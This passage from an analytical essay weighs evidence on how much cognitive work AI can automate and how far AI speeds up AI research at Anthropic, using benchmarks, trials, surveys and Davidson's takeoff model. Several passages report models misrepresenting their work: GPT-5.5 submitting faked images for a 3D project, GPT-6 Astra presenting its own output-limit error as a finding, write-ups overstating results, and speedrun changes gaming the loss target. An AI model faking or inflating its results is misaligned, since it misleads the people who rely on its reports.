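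AI companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that came up in the company's research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore roughly three hours or a little less.

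*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these records with extrapolations of METR's trend at 80% reliability. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that the 80% horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

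Some of this gap comes from tasks that no agent could have finished, an objection Naam discusses. If a tenth of real tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing permissions, an AI must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a fifth are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any length. At OpenAI, the 50% horizon is about 15 times the 80% horizon, compared with about five times on METR's original tasks. A larger ratio is expected if many short tasks fail for reasons other than length. The 80% horizon of 12 minutes is therefore a poor guide to what the AI could do in a company that had removed such obstacles. The 50% horizon of three hours is less sensitive to them, and it is still far below 27 hours.

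### Trials with software developers

METR's time horizons don't show how much time AI saves a person, let alone whether AI will soon replace a large part of the office workforce. The time saved also depends on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing the rest themselves. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace many of these workers.

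METR has measured this directly in two randomised trials. Experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and the developers recorded how long each task took. METR (2026) published the second trial's results in February, alongside those of the first.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
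|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, developers from the first trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first result surprised the participants, who still believed after the trial that AI had sped them up. That trial tested early-2025 AI tools with programmers who knew their code very well, so it does not show that AI slowed programmers in general. The second trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Its estimates were more favourable to AI, but both groups' intervals include zero effect.

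METR considers the second trial unreliable because its data tended to leave out the developers who gained most from AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

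An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 80% on the other 40. Using AI on all 100 would cut the total from 1,000 hours to 650, a saving of 35%. If the developer submits only the first 60 tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 5%.

METR thinks selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, so the real bias may be smaller. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for large gains among the tasks that remained. The average speed-up was 6%, rising to 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially, and the developer who gained most had a speed-up of 25%. So if AI was already making some programmers several times faster in late 2025, almost all of that benefit was in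 work the trial did not cover.

Agents create another measurement problem. Developers often work on something else while an agent runs, and the hours recorded for a task then no longer measure the effort it took. People with agents also choose different projects, including some they would never have attempted without them.

METR's newer design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This is a large gain from a few months of AI progress, on a task whose result a computer can score. The study can't show how much either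 model helps compared with working without AI.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete paid projects. Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and other institutions introduced it in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web development. The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each on average. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours per project, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元.

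An AI receives the client's written brief and files and must return finished work in the right formats. Human judges compare the AI's work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
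| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other very strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21% in the same comparison, roughly half the best score.

Part of this growth came from how the models were run. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Each Fable 5 project had a budget of up to $150, against $50 for the other models. Export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but counting all the remaining projects as failures would still give Fable 5 a score of 14.6%.

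These aids are legitimate in a test of automation because Davidson's definition allows organisations to rearrange their work around AI, and an automatic reviewer is a simple rearrangement. A task also counts only if automating it is profitable. A budget of $150 for a project worth $600 on average leaves room for a profit if the client can tell whether the work is good.

That condition is hard to meet. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI, the AI judges ranked the models in about the right order but overstated the automation rate by a factor of almost three for GPT-5.5 and about 2.5 for Opus 4.8. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the model's shape. A firm using AI for such work would still need someone who could make that check.

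The projects also differ from METR's tasks in that the time a person needs is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed. A model that completes a data analysis that would take a person a week can fail to make a short animation. This seriously weakens forecasts of economy-wide automation based on a trend in time horizons.

The 41.3% automation rate was measured on a sample of freelance work and can't be applied to all paid cognitive work. Freelancers' clients do part of the work themselves by deciding what they want, writing it down and collecting the files. An employee doing the same kind of work would also attend meetings, notice problems that nobody had described and remember what went wrong last time. The sample also overrepresents design and media, and it contains nothing from nursing, teaching, shopkeeping or management, which account for much of the world's pay.

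### Professional tasks and work at Epoch AI

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, covers a broader set of 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and others in the same occupation compare the AI's results with the professionals' without knowing which are which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in about 71% of comparisons.

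In the same winter, the best system on the Remote Labor Index still completed fewer than 5% of projects. The GDPval score was more than ten times higher, although both tests use real professional work and human judges. GDPval's tasks are mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit language models, and each comes with the material needed to complete it. Its judges also choose between two results, so an AI can win with work that an employer would send back for correction.

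Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of economic output, as GDPval does. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to be most useful, such as chip design, biology and trading. That is sensible for comparing new models, but GDPval's approach is closer to what is needed here because the 2023 model weights tasks by pay. Kan and colleagues also say that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify paying for the best model, which does affect the share of paid work AI can do.

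In October 2026, Epoch AI applied a stricter standard when it tested six models on 11 tasks from its staff's regular work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the criteria they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

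The errors were substantial. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphics, produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports the next round, in which Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

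An AI can average 82% and still pass no tasks, because a pass requires meeting every criterion. If a task has ten criteria and an AI meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. If it met each one 93% of the time, it would meet all ten about half the time. A small further rise in the average could therefore turn many failures into passes within a short period.

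The lack of any passes also understates what AI can do, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. The test is also small, and research organisations do an unusual amount of open-ended work. The result is best read as evidence that AI can't yet replace skilled staff on the tasks they consider central to their jobs.

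### Which tasks people hand over

Usage records show what people choose to delegate to AI, which is different from what AI could do. The Anthropic Economic Index matches sampled Claude conversations to an official US list of the tasks in each occupation. Its first report, in February 2025, found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only about 4%.

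In the September 2025 report, users handed Claude a task rather than working through it jointly in about half of conversations in the Claude app. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, the figure was 77%. Programming was the largest category in both settings. These numbers predate the coding agents of 2026, so delegation has very likely increased since. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in an estimate that METR quoted, found that by February 2026 Anthropic's agent Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software.

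Neither source measures the share of work that AI does. A legal task can be listed because of a single conversation, even if lawyers do that task without AI in every other case. A commit can be anything from a one-word correction to a whole new program. When someone delegates a task to AI and then rewrites the answer, the rewriting isn't recorded.

### Why few jobs are fully automated

The cost of checking explains much of the distance between test scores and jobs. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an AI gets it right with probability p, and the person needs c hours to check the result. If the person redoes every failure from the start, the average time is

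c + (1 − p) × T

If a task takes a person three hours and checking the AI's work takes half an hour, an AI that succeeds 46% of the time reduces the average to about 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. At a 90% success rate the saving is 73%, and at 10% the person would have been faster without the AI. The employer still needs the person in all three cases, because somebody has to know which results are wrong. Automation in Davidson's sense requires the AI to succeed often enough, or its failures to do little enough harm, that nobody needs to check its work.

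Work is easy to check when a computer can do the checking, but the only way to find out whether a research plan or a marketing campaign is good may be to carry it out.

Jobs also combine many kinds of task. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, but adds that most actual jobs involve other tasks too. If AI did all of an accountant's spreadsheet work, the accountant would still have to question clients and defend judgements. The firm might then need fewer accountants, but it couldn't give any accountant's whole job to an AI.

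The 2023 model counts tasks rather than jobs, so the absence of fully automated jobs is only weak evidence against AI being able to do a high share of tasks. Epoch AI's results are stronger evidence because they show AI failing at individual tasks.

### A range for the share

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough upper limit. If people who work mainly at computers earn between a third and a half of the world's pay for cognitive work, and AI could take over 41% of what they do, then AI could do between 14% and 21% of cognitive work, measured by pay. Both assumptions are generous. Much of the world's pay goes to work in shops, farms, vehicles, hospitals and classrooms, where thinking is mixed with physical activity or dealing with people, and tasks within an organisation are harder to hand over than freelance projects with a complete brief.

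For a lower limit, suppose AI could take over half of software work and other work that a computer can check, and nothing else. If such work earns 3% of cognitive pay, AI could take over work that earns 1.5%. This is probably too low, because AI can also do some work with documents, translation, customer questions and design. It is close to the 1.2% that revenue implies after allowing for slow adoption.

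Davidson's definition gives organisations a year to adapt, which raises the estimate, because most tests give a general-purpose model an unfamiliar task. In a year, a firm could collect examples, remove the obstacles that stop agents and build automatic checks. The definition also requires enough computing power, which lowers the estimate. If AI costs a quarter as much as the labour it replaces, which was the upper limit for Fable 5 on an average freelance project, taking over 6% of cognitive tasks would cost $750 billion a year. That is more than four times what customers were spending on generative AI in June 2026, when computing power was already scarce.

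The evidence is consistent with anything from about 1% to about 20%, and most of it best fits values between 3% and 10%. The model's 6% trigger for wake-up is in the middle of that narrower range, so AI may or may not have reached it. AI has probably not reached 20%, so the 20-to-100 span has probably not begun in the general economy.

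## How far AI has automated and sped up AI research

The 2023 model's best-guess span would be about two and a half times as long if AI didn't help develop its successors and expand the economy. So far, AI can probably take over no more than a tenth of all paid cognitive work. But AI companies use AI far more heavily than most employers do, and their research drives this part of the model. Most of the evidence about AI's role in that research comes from one company, Anthropic.

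### From automated tasks to faster research

In Davidson's equations, automating a share x of research tasks yields the smallest gain when AI does just enough of those tasks to keep pace with the people who have moved to the remaining ones.

The gain is larger if AI does far more of its tasks than people ever did, for example by running every check ten times instead of once. With Davidson's best guess for bottlenecks (ρ = −0.5), the limits are:

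1/(1 − x) ≤ gain in research work ≤ 1/(1 − x)³

| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum gain | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.95x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 80% | 5x | 125x |

Most of the gain comes late, so a small speed-up at 20% is compatible with a very large one later. The range is also wide, even for a known x, because the speed-up depends on how much AI labour the company can afford and how useful the extra labour is.

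These gains in research work speed up AI progress by a smaller amount, because ideas also have to be tested. Testing a better training method, for example, occupies chips for hours or weeks. If a project takes a month of human work followed by a month of computing, an AI that did the human part instantly would only double the number of projects finished in a year. To do better, a company would need more chips, smaller experiments or a better choice of what to test.

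### What Claude does at Anthropic

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

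Neither figure measures the model's x. The code figure measures how much of the text of the code Claude writes, and writing code is only one of the tasks in AI research. Engineers still decide what to build, describe it to Claude and review the result. If writing code had taken a fifth of researchers' time before AI, writing 90% of the code would amount to 18% of their work, and less if reviewing Claude's code used some of the time saved. Code can need review even when it passes automatic tests. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

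The 26% figure is closer to x because it covers research as a whole, but it could be too low or too high. It leaves out tasks that Claude does within projects led by people, and there may be many of these. Cheap AI labour also makes it worth running experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run, which raises Claude's share without automating any task that people used to do. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work. People also spend time supervising Claude, which Davidson's definition of automation would not allow.

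If the models applied the same standard throughout, the growth in that share, from under 1% to 26% in six months, is more informative than its level. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extrapolated this growth and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-complete automation plausible by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is of the same kind, which Anthropic isn't sure of. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that most progress between major breakthroughs is incremental work, which Claude handles well, but that it is unclear whether existing training methods can also produce good research judgement.

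### How much faster researchers work

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with each generation of Claude. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x, according to a thread that wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong. In an April 2026 survey about Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported a gain of about 4x. By autumn, they were informally reporting about 12x from models the company hadn't released.

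METR's first trial with outside developers showed that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. After the 4x result, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people had spent answering it.

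Survey estimates of AI's effect depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In another survey, METR (2026) asked people who use AI tools about both. They reported a median gain of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. The gain in speed can be larger because some of the extra output, such as unnecessary charts, has little value. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x for March 2027.

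Outside estimates have been lower than those of Anthropic's staff. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the gain in AI research labour at about 1.7x in mid-2026, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding alone was 2x. METR's trials with outside developers found even smaller gains, but METR thinks its latest estimate is probably a lower bound.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid opinions altogether by working backwards from code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In Kwa's July note for METR (2026), a researcher divides the day between coding and everything else. AI speeds up each hour of coding by a factor g, and the researcher then rearranges the day to get the most done. The overall gain U and the increase in code M are

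U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where β is the share of the day that coding took before AI, and σ is how easily extra code makes up for less of the other work. When σ is 1, these reduce to U = M^β. If coding took half the day, eight times as much code implies that researchers became 2.8 times as productive. The answer hardly depends on σ, since values of 0.5 and 2 give 2.7x and 2.9x. It depends heavily on β. If coding took only a quarter of the day, the gain falls to 1.7x, the same as Greenblatt's estimate.

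The calculation also treats every line of code as equally useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure for the second quarter of 2026 almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. The measure became harder to use in the third quarter, when daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to the securities filing. With M at 45 and coding at half the day, Kwa's equations give 3.7x to 12x as σ goes from 0.5 to 2. Claude was probably writing a lot of code that people would never have thought worth the effort, since it's hard to believe that researchers became several times more productive between spring and summer.

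### Why progress speeds up by less

A large gain in labour shrinks twice on its way to becoming progress in AI. It shrinks first because software research also needs experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a rule of Greenblatt's for this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the labour alone multiplies software progress by 1.46. The gain shrinks again because effective compute also depends on physical compute, which faster researchers don't increase directly. At the rates measured since 2023, physical compute adds about 0.60 OOMs a year (4x) and algorithms about 0.48 (3x). If AI multiplies research labour by U and the chips available for experiments stay on their old path, then

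overall speed-up = (0.60 + 0.48 × U^0.55) / 1.08

| Gain in research labour | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x (Greenblatt) | 1.3x | 1.15x |
| 2.8x (Kwa, if coding took half the day) | 1.8x | 1.3x |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff survey) | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| 8.6x | 3.3x | 2x |
| 12x (informal reports from staff) | 3.9x | 2.3x |

Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, which fits the first two rows.

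In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from a doubling of overall progress to the increase in research labour it would require. Software progress would have to speed up by roughly 2x to 3x. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to rise by the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that it would have to reach 10x after several months. This is like having every researcher work ten times as fast, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many researchers, because people get in one another's way.

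Cotra notes that 10x is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the match only weakly supports either number. Cotra's figure is based on the assumption that AI has doubled the pace of progress, and the staff's figure comes from the kind of self-report that has been wrong before.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That premise comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks between August and October. They conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They didn't ask to try unreleased models themselves, but Anthropic shared those models' scores and the dates when most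 employees could first use them (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. METR is uncertain how performance on these tasks relates to real-world ability. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's.

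The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate includes unreleased models. Without the newest of them, it was about 1.7, and the public scores could reflect a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the extra data points rule this out.

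Other ways of analysing the scores give between 1.1x and 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. Anthropic's older models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate the company's improvement since, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The 1.4x figure roughly matches the ordinary ECI, where the best score rose 20 points in a year against a trend of 14.

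METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026. It thinks other factors probably played a role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, and researchers described only early signs of such contributions.

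Outsiders can't check the most important step, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it said this material could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment, but it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

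Anthropic's own statements are broadly consistent with METR's result. In August the company's public risk report put the speed-up below 2x. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, and that METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told prospective shareholders that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has.

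### Tests of research ability

If AI has automated a large part of research, it should also do well on tests of research ability. Results so far are uneven.

AI does best at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best models then were less than a third as efficient as those experts.

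This matters because many forecasters expected AI to learn judgement about experiments last, and because it eases the shortage of computing power. If the result held for a company's largest experiments, an experiment budget that goes 2.3 times as far would speed up software progress by about 1.45x under Greenblatt's rule. However, eight tasks are a small sample, and the test could only include tasks with answers the testers could score.

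Inventing a new method has proved much harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem, and they already knew about the method.

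Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. The agents worked on two unpublished research questions and did all the engineering. The researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, but failure despite completed engineering is consistent with AI being better at carrying out research than at judging whether it is any good.

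METR took another approach, using what it calls an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. A company gets better value from the agent below that budget and from a person above it. METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes. Muon, an optimiser from the contest, is now widely used.

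METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to beat a record from March 2026.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement that held up when METR repeated the test | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
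| Horizon if a 1% improvement costs a person $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if a 1% improvement costs a person $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |
| Share of the improvement the contest's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up. The better models found improvements equal to one or two contributions early on, then mostly adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. The maintainer called one of its ideas, a faster way of loading data, the best of the batch, but described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". Some of the proposed changes exploited the exact loss target and would have been useless elsewhere.

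METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in this contest. The result may understate what AI contributes at a company. METR's set-up was wasteful, with experiments taking 70% to 90% of the money, and it tested agents without human help. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were also well behind the models Anthropic was using by October.

Every model of the feedback loop needs an assumption about how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and the speedrun offers some evidence on this. The human labor needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If that held generally, faster research wouldn't lose its effect as Cotra expects it to. METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of the hours people spent are rough. Computing power wasn't the obstacle at this scale, and one contestant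 said that ideas were the bottleneck. But a test on a small model takes two minutes, whereas a test on a frontier model can cost millions of dollars.

### Whether the feedback loop explains the acceleration

The timing is evidence against AI having started the faster rise in Anthropic's scores, which began in October 2025. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026, and the models released between those dates came from even earlier research. AI may have helped people code faster in that period, but it could hardly have doubled the pace of progress. nostalgebraist's breakdown of ECI scores suggests a simpler cause, that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI's 2024 jump.

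METR accepts that other factors contributed then, but attributes most of the later acceleration to AI. If the pace stayed at about 2x while Claude's share of research rose from 1% to 26%, the earlier causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew. Or progress may have sped up further during the year. A single line fitted to a year of scores can't distinguish these possibilities, and METR's reasons are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

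Tadepalli offers another cause, extra computing power. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the company has good reason to give them K times as much compute. Under Greenblatt's rule, software progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K, with labour accounting for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% is split the same way, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and the extra compute for 36%.

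METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this argument, because experiments use a separate and larger part of the research budget. The argument's weak point is that Anthropic may not have been able to give researchers that much more compute, even though its computing budget was growing quickly. Chips were scarce, and any used for experiments were unavailable for training runs or paying customers. If Anthropic increased research compute by less than K, AI deserves more of the credit.

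The extra compute could count as part of the feedback, since AI made it worth buying. But a company can't keep raising the share of its chips it uses for experiments, so this part of the acceleration would end sooner than the part that comes from better AI researchers.

Evidence from other companies is inconclusive. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, but a delayed expansion of its training runs could explain that. Earlier in 2026, Todd thought researchers had become more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). METR's assessment has since led many forecasters to expect faster progress, though it is only one study of one company.

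The next table uses Davidson's formula to check whether the claims are consistent with each other. For each overall speed-up, it shows the gain in labour needed to produce it and the corresponding share of research tasks automated. It assumes that the whole speed-up comes from AI and from any compute that AI made worth adding.

| Overall speed-up | Compute for experiments | Gain in labour needed | Share of research tasks automated |
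|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | stays on its old path | 8.6x | 51% to 88% |
| 2x | rises in step with labour | 3.3x | 33% to 69% |
| 1.4x | stays on its old path | 3.2x | 32% to 69% |
| 1.4x | rises in step with labour | 1.9x | 19% to 48% |

If other causes get a fifth of the credit, these shares fall by only a few percentage points. The top row is hard to reconcile with AI that can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, or with agents that produce a 1.5% improvement for $10,000. The bottom row fits the tests better and also fits Claude leading about a quarter of the research.

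Even the bottom row may be too high, because the formula counts only tasks that AI has taken over completely. A researcher who finishes an analysis in half the time with Claude's help has become more productive without automating anything, and much of the gain at Anthropic probably comes from this kind of help. AI may have automated 20% of research tasks there by late 2026, as Crox's central scenario predicts, but the speed-up isn't enough to show that it has.

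The speed-up is larger than Crox expected. In his scenario, AI barely affects the overall pace until 2028, so even a 1.4x speed-up in 2026 would be well ahead of schedule. But only continued acceleration would show that this is the feedback in the model rather than a one-off gain. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. One year at a higher pace is too short to show whether the acceleration is compounding.

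## How the answer depends on the starting date and the size of the gap

The length of the span is roughly the effective compute gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute. Researchers have measured the growth rate fairly well since 2023. Nobody has measured the gap, and estimates of what AI can do are too imprecise to date when it reaches 20% of cognitive tasks. The same record of fast progress is therefore consistent with a span of about one year or more than seven, depending on the size of the gap and the starting date.

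### Distance divided by speed

The table shows how long it would take to cross gaps of different sizes, based on simple division rather than a new run of the 2023 model. The faster speed is the measured 12x a year, or 1.08 OOMs. The slower speed, 5x a year or 0.7 OOMs, allows for weaker growth in spending or algorithms. The columns with AI's help show the time divided by 2.5, the reduction Davidson got from the simulation.

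| Gap | Years at 1.08 OOMs a year | With AI's help | Years at 0.7 OOMs a year | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 3.3 OOMs (Monte Carlo median) | 3.1 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 OOMs (best guess) | 3.7 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 OOMs | 5.6 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| 8 OOMs | 7.4 | 3.0 | 11.4 | 4.6 |

A three-year span fits a gap of about 2 OOMs if growth slows and AI doesn't help. It also fits a gap of about 8 OOMs if growth stays fast and AI helps as much as the simulation suggests. Davidson considered anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, so a three-year span would fit almost his whole range.

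*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the 2023 model, also divides the gap by the growth rate, but with older numbers. In its middle case, effective compute grows 1.3 OOMs a year and crosses a gap of 3.5 OOMs in about three years. Its aggressive case takes six months (1 OOM at 2 a year), and its conservative case takes 16 years (8 OOMs at 0.5 a year). If the measured speed lasts, even 8 OOMs would take only 7.4 years without AI's help, so the long end of the forecast shrinks far more than the middle.

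The 2.5-fold reduction is a rough guide at best, because Davidson simulated it for much slower growth. A simple calculation shows why the reduction is about this size. Suppose AI that can do a share x of tasks multiplies all growth by 1/(1 − x). Each part of the gap then takes (1 − x) times as long to cross as it would without AI's help. On the model's automation curve, (1 − x) averages 0.42 between 20% and 100%, which cuts the time by a factor of 2.4 whatever the starting speed.

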